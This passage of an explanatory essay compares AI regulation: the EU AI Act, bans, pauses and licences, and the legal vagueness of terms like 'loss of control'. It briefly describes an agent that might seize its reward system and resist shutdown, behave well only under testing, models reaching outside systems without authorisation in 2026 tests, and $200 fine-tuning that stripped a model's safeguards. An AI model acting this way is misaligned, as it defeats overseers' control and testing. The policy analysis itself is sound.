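- harmful manipulation, such as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations.

Anthropic's list is similar to the Code's but includes automated research instead of manipulation. The Code's four risks are a minimum, because its signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

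If Larkspur signed, it would first write a safety framework that defines levels of risk in measurable terms and states which levels it will accept. For each risk, it would test the model, work out how harm could occur, and estimate how likely and severe it would be. It would then compare the result with its own limits, leaving a margin for error. If the risk was too high, Larkspur would have to add safeguards or hold back the model.

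Larkspur would send the Commission's AI Office a report on this by the time it released the model. It would normally also need outside evaluators, unless the model was similar to one already shown to be safe or Larkspur could not find anyone qualified. If thieves copied the model's weights, Larkspur would have five days to report the theft, even if nobody had been hurt.

As in California, the company sets its own limits. But the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

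The Act is weaker before a company places a model on the market, because it does not apply to research, testing or development at that stage. Signatories to the Code are expected to assess models during development if they intend to release them. But a powerful model that a company keeps for its own use may fall outside the rules, which would leave the risk of losing control of it unaddressed.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

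In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The prohibitions and the rules on general-purpose models were already in force, as CMS (2026) explains in a summary of the new timetable, and they stayed in force:

| Rules | Date they apply from | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | None |
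| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Four more months to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market |
| Two new prohibitions | 2 December 2026 | Added |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later |

The European Union justified the postponement by pointing out that technical standards were late and that governments had been slow to set up national authorities. That is a fair reason, because without standards Siftwell's maker would have to guess how much testing was enough. However, the rules for high-risk systems are the part of the Act most likely to affect people looking for work, a loan or a university place, and the main safeguards will now take effect more than three years after the Act came into force.

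Some applicants may wait even longer. If Siftwell's maker lawfully sells one copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Software companies update their products often, so the exemption may not last long for many of them, but it gives them a reason to launch early and avoid major improvements.

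The Omnibus also made the Act stricter. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, counts ten prohibited practices, up from eight. The two new prohibitions cover AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

For a general image generator, these prohibitions work much like a duty to take precautions. A company may sell a generator that could produce such images if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as filters and a way to respond to reports of abuse. The company breaks the law if it lacks those safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the images. An app designed to undress people in photographs is illegal whatever filters it has, unless it can reliably establish that the person depicted agreed.

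### The objection from rights

Some critics object to basing the Act on risk. The digital rights organisation Access Now made this argument in February 2021, two months before the Commission proposed the Act, in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*. It accepted that a company can sensibly weigh risks to its own operations, but objected to companies weighing their interests against other people's fundamental rights, especially when they profit from finding that the risk is low.

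Suppose hiring software called Siftwell screens 100,000 applicants and saves employers 10 euros on each, or 1 million euros in total. It wrongly rejects 1,000 people, and an economist values each lost opportunity at 500 euros, for a total harm of 500,000 euros. Siftwell would pass a test that compares costs with benefits. But if it rejected those 1,000 people because of a disability, the employers' savings, however large, would not excuse the discrimination, because the applicants have a right to equal treatment.

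Access Now wanted every AI system, public or private, to undergo a human rights impact assessment, and would have made the developer or user prove that the system violated no rights. It worried that officials would class harmful systems as low-risk. For example, software that guesses a person's gender from their face systematically misgenders transgender people, though many people consider it trivial. Access Now would have banned this and other uses, including biometric mass surveillance, because it thought no safeguard could make them acceptable.

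This approach combines a mild blanket rule with strict, narrow bans. The impact assessment would apply to a spam filter as well as to Siftwell, while the bans would cover only named uses.

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023), a law professor at the University of Colorado, makes the more general criticism that risk regulation usually takes a technology's use for granted and focuses on repairing the technology. The duties for Siftwell fit this description. Its maker must check the data and let recruiters override scores, but nobody has to show that scoring people is a good way to hire them.

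Kaminski also argues that risk regulation prioritises harms that are easy to count. An inspector can measure how often a medical system recommends the wrong dose, but it is much harder to measure the loss of dignity when a machine rejects someone without explanation. Because risk analysis considers whole populations, it can also lead regulators to dismiss a severe harm to a few people if the benefit to everyone else is large enough.

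Even a harm that looks measurable may involve a political choice. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. If Siftwell identifies every qualified person correctly, it is equally accurate for both groups but selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Making the rates equal would mean rejecting qualified men or choosing unqualified women. Engineers can measure either kind of fairness, but their measurements cannot determine which one the law should require. Kaminski objects that the draft Act left many such decisions to private standards bodies.

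She also objected that when risk regulation fails, it often gives injured people no compensation, and that without their lawsuits regulators lose a source of information about what is going wrong. She thought the boundaries between the draft's tiers were probably too sharp, since a system just below the high-risk tier could escape regulation entirely.

### Replies to the objection

The Act addresses this objection most directly through its prohibitions. An employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions, however much money that would save, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. The Act bans practices like this whatever their benefits, as Access Now asked.

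The EU's AI Act prohibits less than campaigners wanted. A civil society statement published by Amnesty International (2021) called for a broad ban on emotion recognition, but the final prohibition covers only workplaces and education. The statement also asked legislators to remove the broad exceptions that allowed remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. The police can still use it in real time to search for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or find suspects in serious crimes, normally with permission from a judge or independent authority.

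The second reply is that Article 27 requires some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. They must identify who could be harmed and plan how to respond if someone is. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public employment agency would have to do an assessment before using Siftwell, but an ordinary private employer would not. Organisations also do the assessment themselves, while Access Now wanted independent experts and regulators to do it.

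Other laws fill part of the gap. The EU's data protection and anti-discrimination laws apply to Siftwell whatever its level of risk, and a rejected applicant can sue under them. Compensation is less certain. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so applicants mostly depend on these EU laws and on national rules about damages.

Rights also conflict with each other, and someone has to weigh them. The new prohibition on intimate images protects the person depicted but restricts what other people can create and publish. The European Union had to defend it as a justified and proportionate interference with freedom of expression, and limited it to realistic images of identifiable people. A law based entirely on rights would still require such judgements, but companies with a financial interest would not make them.

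Kaminski still thinks risk regulation may be a "good-enough fit". In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she notes that AI often causes harm on a large scale and in ways that are hard to trace, which makes it difficult for people to sue. A rejected applicant may never find out that Siftwell scored them. She also points out that risk regulation can be precautionary, as it is for medicines and nuclear reactors in the United States.

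The objection from rights is therefore most convincing against uses that would be wrong even if the technology worked perfectly, such as mass surveillance. It is less convincing as a reason to abandon risk assessment for a tool like Siftwell, since human recruiters discriminate too and testing may show which discriminates more. It also gives little guidance on catastrophic misuse, because everyone agrees that people have a right not to die in an engineered pandemic, and a regulator still has to estimate which models make one more likely.

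### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the European law, it places extra duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as hiring, lending and health care, and requires labels on AI-generated content. It also sets safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. But it prohibits no practices, and its maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maker of a Korean Siftwell would therefore have to manage its risks and tell people about the AI, but would risk a much smaller fine for doing this badly.

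Colorado tried something closer to the European high-risk tier. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including through risk management programmes and impact assessments. Businesses objected to the cost, and Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

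The replacement, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the general duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments. Instead, people must be told when automated technology plays a part in an important decision about them, and those who are turned down can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and seek human review. Colorado reduced the burden on companies by removing most of the risk regulation, but it kept a short list of individual rights. An applicant whom Siftwell rejected could challenge that decision, but no one would have to check in advance whether Siftwell was rejecting a thousand others for the same reason.

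## The case for blanket rules: bans, pauses and licences

Colorado's new law helps people only after an automated system has played a part in a decision about them. Even the stricter frontier laws let a company train a powerful model first, and officials step in only if someone finds a problem. Supporters of blanket rules want developers of the most capable systems to get permission before they start, or want nobody to build such systems.

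### Who has to prove what

The usual argument for blanket rules is precaution. If a mistake could be catastrophic and permanent, whoever wants to proceed should first have to show that doing so is safe. The precautionary approach differs from ordinary regulation only when the evidence is unclear, since both would stop a model that obviously helps people make nerve gas.

Suppose developers finish 100 new models, of which 5 are dangerous. Tests show that 70 are safe and 2 are dangerous, but are inconclusive for the other 28, which include 3 dangerous ones. If the regulator has to prove danger, it can stop only 2 models, and 3 dangerous ones are released. If developers have to prove safety, no dangerous model is released, but 25 harmless ones are withheld. This precautionary rule does better if releasing a dangerous model causes more than about eight times the harm of withholding a safe one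 (25 ÷ 3). A chatbot that promises customers the wrong refunds probably doesn't reach that threshold, while a model that could help someone start a pandemic easily does.

Some people in the industry think the danger is large. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 25%, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. One bullet in six chambers is a risk of about 17%, lower than Amodei's figure, although "badly" could mean something much less than everyone's death. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asks how governments should respond if the chance of human extinction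 were "only" 10%. It proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades.

These figures are personal judgements, but the precautionary argument doesn't depend on a precise figure. With 8 billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

Waiting can also kill people. If advanced AI would have found a cure for a cancer, some patients will die during the delay, and their deaths are permanent too. The usual reply is that a late cure still saves later patients, whereas humanity cannot recover from extinction. This reply is strong when extinction is a real possibility, but much weaker when the worst outcome is an expensive cyberattack.

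Deciding what would count as proof of safety is harder. A drug company can run a trial and count how many patients recover, but researchers have not agreed on an equivalent test for a system that might escape human control. If no developer could meet the standard, requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban.

### Regulating AI as a technology

Arbel, Tokson and Lin make a legal case for controlling AI "as a technology" in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They want rules that begin during research and development and supplement rules on particular uses.

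Some supporters of blanket rules think AI differs from earlier inventions. Models learn to do things that nobody programmed, and some of these abilities surprise their developers. For example, people found that ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained to work with language, could play chess well. Developers also can't explain much of what happens inside a model. Models are also easy to copy, and anyone with an ordinary internet connection could download Meta's Llama 2 in a little over an hour. AI systems also increasingly make plans and carry them out by themselves.

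Their opening example shows why a developer's safeguards may not be enough. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a Meta language model how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, and the model refused. They then spent about $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, after which the model gave step-by-step advice. Training the original model had cost an estimated $5 million.

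The surest protection against this would have been a rule on whether Meta could publish the model's weights at all. A law on uses would not have prevented it, since releasing influenza is already a crime and the attacker may not care. Nor would a law that only required safeguards, because Meta's model had them. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily safeguards come off than of how close anyone was to a pandemic.

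The range of possible harms is another reason to regulate the technology itself. Arbel and colleagues discuss discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy, unemployment, military uses and threats to democracy, along with the alignment problem, the unsolved difficulty of making AI systems pursue their goals while respecting human values. A banking regulator would notice the fraud and an employment regulator the discrimination, but neither would be responsible for the model behind both. Because the harms and benefits are both uncertain, the three law professors favour precaution. They say this is "not a luddite argument", and they give the potential benefits equal weight. They ask for tight oversight and investment in safety research, measures well short of a ban.

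The main weakness of this argument is that much of it applies only to some AI. A spam filter doesn't plan or act on its own, and its abilities rarely surprise anyone. If the rules covered only highly capable general-purpose models, they would look much like the frontier laws, except that they could also apply to dangers nobody had thought to list. Frontier laws require developers to look for listed dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

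### When no test can settle the question

A regulator that grants permission needs a way to tell safe systems from dangerous ones. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen and colleagues, including Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argued that no test can do this both safely and conclusively for long-term planning agents, which choose their actions to achieve a goal over a long period.

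An agent that manages a pension fund might learn from a reward that depends on the fund's reported balance over the next 20 years. It could earn that reward by investing well. If it were capable enough, it could earn more by seizing the computer that reports the balance and preventing anyone from switching it off.

To find out whether the agent would do this, testers have to give it an opportunity. A failed test could itself be the disaster if the opportunity is real, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a simulation and behave well until its release. Cohen and colleagues concluded that developers should not build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

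Testing for rare failures is hard even when the system isn't trying to pass. After *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that:

*failure rate < 3 ÷ n (approximately)*

Showing that a system fails less than once in a million tasks therefore takes about 3 million tests without a failure. The formula also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. If the system can tell when it is being tested, the results are very little evidence of how it will behave in use.

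The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that testing can be unsafe. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems without authorisation during tests. But some of these cases were partly due to poorly isolated test environments, which engineers can fix. The incidents don't show that every safe test must be inconclusive.

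The argument could also fail if researchers learned to read an agent's goals from its internal workings instead of relying on its behaviour. Until they can, it is a serious objection to licensing very capable long-term planners, because the regulator would have no sound basis for approving them. The argument doesn't apply to agents that only do short tasks, such as booking a flight. Regulators would still have to decide how capable is too capable, and an agent that can hide its intentions may also be able to hide its abilities.

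### How licences, pauses and bans work

A licence forbids an activity to everyone who lacks permission. Officials can refuse a licence, unlike a registration under the FRONTIER Act.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing AI. Companies would need a licence from an independent oversight body to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. The body could audit licensed companies, which would have to manage risks, test their models before deployment, govern their data and report incidents.

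A regulator can require a licence before training or before release. If Larkspur, the imaginary developer, needed permission only to release a model, it could still lose control of the model during internal use. If Larkspur needed permission to train, the regulator could examine its security, monitoring and planned computing power, but could not know which abilities the model would develop. A careful system would probably require permission at both points.

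The same two senators proposed a weaker control in a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Secretary of Energy would set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI systems. Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, describes these as systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill would bar developers from deploying such a system unless they complied with the programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

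A pause stops everyone for a time, however careful they are. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of another Sanders bill, quotes a well-known open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also quotes a statement in which Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others call for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. This prohibition is closer to a pause because it could end.

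| Instrument | How the restriction ends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | For one company at a time, when it gets permission | The Blumenthal–Hawley framework |
| Pause for a set period | When the time runs out, unless someone extends it | The open letter's six months |
| Pause with a condition | When someone meets the condition | The Hinton and Bengio statement |
| Permanent ban | Only if the legislature repeals it | The superintelligence clause in the Sanders–Casar bill |

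Congress can repeal any law, so even a permanent ban need not last forever. But companies would first have to persuade Congress to repeal it, which makes investing in a superintelligence project much riskier than under a conditional pause. Under a pause, companies can resume once someone meets the condition, so they have a reason to keep preparing.

The pension agent is a good candidate for a ban, or for a pause until researchers can establish what such an agent would do. A licence better suits the general-purpose models that worry Arbel and colleagues, since some of those models may be safe enough to approve.

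### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced a bill on 3 September 2026 that combines a ban, a pause and licences. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 September. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*).

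The definition of superintelligence changed between those two dates. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains".

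On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model. According to Axios, the company's president said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person. If he was right, the first definition would arguably have banned a product already on sale. The later definition is harder to meet, but it is unclear from either summary whether "human" means an average adult or the best expert in each field.

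A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general ability. This would cover a specialised hacking system that could disable every power grid at once. Regulators could not test for such an ability by letting the system try, so they would have to infer it from smaller tests.

The bill also addresses "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Published accounts disagree about their effect. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with these characteristics, while Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) describes self-modification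 as a warning sign. Crowell & Moring lists similar abilities, including breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down, but treats them as part of the definition of superintelligence. If any one of these characteristics were enough for a ban, even a chatbot that can bluff at poker would qualify, because it can deceive humans, and the bill would reach far beyond superintelligence.

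The pause would begin at once and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan writes that it would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The pause has no fixed end date, so its length would depend heavily on the president. A president who wanted development to resume could fill the posts quickly and approve lenient rules, while one who opposed AI could leave the posts empty for years.

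Licensing would replace the pause. A company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, so officials would examine a model at both points where Larkspur might cause harm. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

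The penalties are far heavier than those in the state frontier laws. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals with no connection to a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly violating the law, which broadly means ignoring a serious risk they knew about. The sponsors compare this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its authorisation, and the government could seize the intellectual property and other assets involved. The company could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to its business.

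Sanders's office argues that the companies have already accepted the principle, citing major developers' statements that they would halt or pause if their systems became hard to operate safely or advanced faster than their safeguards. The argument is a fair criticism of any company that breaks such a promise. But those promises depend on the company's own situation, while the bill would stop every developer above the threshold, including one whose safeguards were working.

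### The same number with different consequences

Anthropic's proposal and the European Union's AI Act also use 10²⁵ operations, but neither prohibits a model for exceeding it:

| Text | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | The developer must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ operations, plus high revenue or spending | The developer must test for four risks and let an independent evaluator review its claims |
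| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ operations or more | Development stops until the new department is ready, and then requires a charter |

Larkspur's existing model is above this threshold. The European law would require Larkspur to test it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, Larkspur would have to stop developing it, however well it performed in tests.

A threshold that includes too many models would therefore do much less harm under the European law than under the American bill. If half the models above the line were harmless, the European rule would have required some unnecessary testing, while the pause would have stopped work on all of them. The bill's sponsors chose a level that about eighteen models had already passed by May 2026, by Epoch AI's count. They can reply that a lower threshold is safer when nobody knows where the danger begins, and that the pause is temporary.

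Casar stresses that the bill would not pause all AI. A hospital could still develop a small model for reading X-rays, for example. The rule is very strict but applies to only a narrow part of the technology, and it is a blanket rule for large models because it makes no exception for safe ones.

### Who wants a ban or a slowdown

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people "shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). These employees know the technology well and have little to gain from stopping their own industry, but a few endorsements don't show what most of their colleagues think.

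Other politicians have developed similar plans:

- Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat whom Michigan elected to the Senate in November 2026, would ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Crowell & Moring reports that he would also create an independent safety agency.
- Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, plans a Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. It would also create criminal penalties for company employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled technical safeguards.
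- In Britain the MP Alex Sobel has proposed legislation similar to Sanders's, with support from the campaign group ControlAI.

A new American group called Irreplaceable wants to stop all frontier AI development. In December 2026 it launched a campaign costing at least a million dollars, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. This argument is more modest than the case for a permanent ban, and someone who expects targeted regulation to eventually work could accept it.

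Public opinion favours slower development. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". This doesn't show that most Americans support a ban, because someone who holds that view could prefer yearly audits or have no opinion on what the government should do.

Local votes are even harder to interpret. Landes cites a count of about 45 ballot measures on data centres in the November elections, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so a town that rejects a data centre may not object to the same computers in another county. Sanders has tried to connect discontent over data centres with AI safety. A draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction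 of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI.

Even some safety campaigners have reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, President Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence. The bill was still in committee in November, and even a Democratic Congress would need his signature or enough votes to override his veto to enact it.

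### Banning something nobody can define

Opponents of a ban on superintelligence argue that it is unclear what would be banned. Sam Raus, a fellow at Young Voices, writes in Townhall that no technical, scientific or legal definition can establish when a model has become superintelligent. He concludes that a broad ban would stop AI models from improving at all, and he would rather regulate what AI does than how intelligent it becomes.

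The objection is particularly strong for a law that can send people to prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. An engineer could reasonably be unsure whether a model beats humans in 49% of domains or 51%, because there is no agreed list of domains to count.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the law often uses a measurable substitute for something it can't define exactly. Legislators who want to stop dangerous driving don't have to define drunkenness, because they can set a limit for alcohol in the blood. Some drivers above the limit could drive home safely, and some tired drivers below it will crash, but everyone knows where the limit is. The Sanders–Casar bill uses computing power and precursor characteristics in a similar way. Other proposals would restrict recursive self-improvement or data centres. Each of these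 proxies would make mistakes:

| Proxy | What it might wrongly include | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | A huge model that only translates or forecasts the weather | A small, dangerous model that learned from a larger one |
| Precursor characteristics | A coding assistant that speeds up ordinary AI research | A model that conceals an ability during tests |
| Recursive self-improvement | A program that automatically tunes a better spam filter | A dangerous model that human engineers designed |
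| New data centres | A building that only runs existing medical software | A training run in a data centre that already exists |

Computing power is the best of these proxies for criminal law, because developers can estimate it before they begin. Larkspur's managers would know that a planned run exceeded 10²⁵ operations, so they could hardly claim they had broken the pause by accident. But computing power also gets worse as a proxy faster than the others as training methods improve. A legislature could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would ban more models that are harmless.

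Precursor characteristics are closer to what people fear, but the law would have to specify how much of each is too much. Almost any useful chemistry model, for example, gives some help to someone designing a weapon. The same problem arises with deception and with AI research done by AI. Raus is therefore wrong that a ban must wait for a definition of superintelligence, but a ban based on proxies shares a measurement problem with targeted regulation.

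## Whether misuse and loss of control can be defined and measured for law

Opponents of a ban on superintelligence say nobody can define what the ban would forbid. Critics make a similar complaint about targeted rules, which rely on terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "loss of control". Part of the complaint is about wording, because a company can't obey a law if it can't tell what the law covers. The other part is about measurement, because even a clearly worded law against models that help people make weapons would achieve little if no test could identify those models.

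### How two lawyers could read the same law

SB 53, in AGORA's copy, and the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act both define catastrophic risk with the phrases "foreseeable and material risk" and "materially contribute". Neither explains how likely a risk must be to count as material, or how much a model must contribute.

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, finds that its new model can help biology students work out why their experiments failed. Some of the same advice would help a person trying to grow a dangerous virus. Larkspur's safety team estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone will use the model in an attack that kills 20,000 people.

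One of Larkspur's lawyers thinks this risk is too remote to be material. The other replies that it amounts to two expected deaths a year, and that carmakers recall vehicles over smaller dangers. They also disagree about whether the attack is foreseeable. The first lawyer would call a harm foreseeable only if the company could describe how it would probably happen. The second thinks the safety team foresaw the attack when it wrote down an estimate. On the second view, a company could make a risk look less foreseeable by not studying it.

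The two lawyers also disagree about "materially contribute." Suppose plotters have a 2% chance of making the virus without the model and a 3% chance with it. Both lawyers do the arithmetic correctly, but the first concludes that if the plotters succeed, the model probably made no difference, because there is a two in three chance that they would have succeeded anyway. The second points out that the model increased their chance of success by half.

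A more definite word might not protect people better. As first proposed, New York's RAISE Act required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If "probable" means more likely than not, both lawyers would agree that Larkspur's model falls outside the definition, but a model with a 40% chance of causing a disaster would fall outside it too. A bill text from the New York State Senate instead uses California's vaguer phrase, which can cover unlikely disasters.

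Both laws would apply to Larkspur whichever lawyer is right, because coverage depends on computing power and company finances. The dispute does affect which dangers Larkspur's safety framework has to address, which incidents it has to report, and what it can tell the public. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If Larkspur announced that its model posed no catastrophic risk, it could cite the first lawyer's opinion in its defence. The exception protects companies from fines over honest judgements, but it also makes dishonest statements harder to catch.

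### "Imminent" danger and lost control

The word "imminent" causes similar trouble. An imminent danger triggers California's 24-hour incident reports and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. Suppose unidentified thieves copy Larkspur's model. One official might call the danger imminent because the thieves could use the model that night, while another might want some sign that they intend to hurt people.

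The bill would at least require officials to explain their emergency orders. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says that each order must state its basis and the conditions for ending it, and that the Secretary of Commerce must rescind it once those conditions are met or the risk has passed. Congress would receive every order, so over several years it could see whether officials used the word consistently. The first company to receive an order, however, would have no earlier orders to guide it.

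"Loss of control" is even less clear. Both texts use the phrase without defining it. Their definitions of catastrophic risk include some risks from a model that evades the control of its "developer or user". Suppose a user tells an agent to stop, but the agent continues for ten minutes because its developer programmed it to save its work first. It has evaded the user's control by following the developer's instructions. The high threshold for deaths and damage keeps most such cases out of the definition of catastrophic risk. But that threshold doesn't apply to the FRONTIER Act's reports on loss of control, so the ambiguity would matter much more often there.

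### "Systemic risk" in Europe

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the European market, because of the models' reach or their effects on matters such as health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the models.

Suppose Larkspur's model is very good at writing political messages. A regulator might see a systemic risk, because the model could mislead millions of voters and the EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as such a risk. Larkspur might reply that much smaller models also write persuasive messages, so the risk isn't specific to the most capable ones. The Act's compute threshold only determines whether Larkspur is presumed to have extra duties, so they could still disagree about which risks those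 duties cover.

European incident reports also require more judgement. According to CSIS, serious incidents include a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, and serious harm to one person. If an AI agent shut off a city's water for a week, some officials would call the disruption reversible because the water came back. Others would call it irreversible because hospitals could not undo the effects of a week without water. An American regulator applying the 50-person threshold would mostly have to count the people hurt, but might have to ignore the incident if there were none. The European definition covers more kinds of harm but is harder to apply.

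### What happened when people tried to classify 106 systems

European companies also have to decide whether ordinary business software is high-risk. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) tested how easily they could do so under the draft law. Working with partner companies, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, developed a method for classifying systems. It then applied the method to 106 systems used in areas such as marketing, accounting and recruitment:

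| Classification | Number of systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

The share of high-risk systems could have been between 18% and 58%, depending on how the unclear cases were classified. The European Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

Nine of the ten human resources systems were clearly high-risk because the draft named recruitment explicitly, but seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear. For example, the draft covered some AI used on behalf of law enforcement authorities, and banks have a legal duty to look for money laundering, so it was unclear whether a bank's detection software was used on the authorities' behalf. Similarly, engineers could not tell whether an AI system still counted as a "safety component" if a second device would prevent an accident when the AI failed.

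These results show that the draft was hard to apply, but 40% probably overstates the share of systems that the law itself left unclear. The reviewers worked from short public descriptions, and appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges that missing information contributed to some of the unclear results. People at the European institutions told appliedAI that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk. Because appliedAI wants companies to adopt AI faster, it also had an interest in showing that the rules were confusing.

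Legislators later added the exemption from the high-risk category for listed systems that pose no significant risk. Companies that want to use it must judge what is significant. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give examples from various sectors, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). An example can settle a question that a definition leaves open, at least for companies whose products closely resemble it.

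A newer study under the final Act, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, could not classify 69 of 628 German start-ups, or 11%. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 40%, because the newer study used an AI model to help with the classification, looked at start-ups rather than individual systems, and counted each start-up by its riskiest product. It was also finished before the draft guidelines came out, so it doesn't measure their effect.

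Its borderline cases show where the remaining doubt comes from. Software that predicts when a machine will break down may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine, which may be critical infrastructure. A program that plans shifts may be low-risk if it uses only the expected number of customers, but high-risk if it considers the characteristics of individual employees. A researcher reading a company's website may not know which version the company sells, but the company does, so it can often resolve the doubt.

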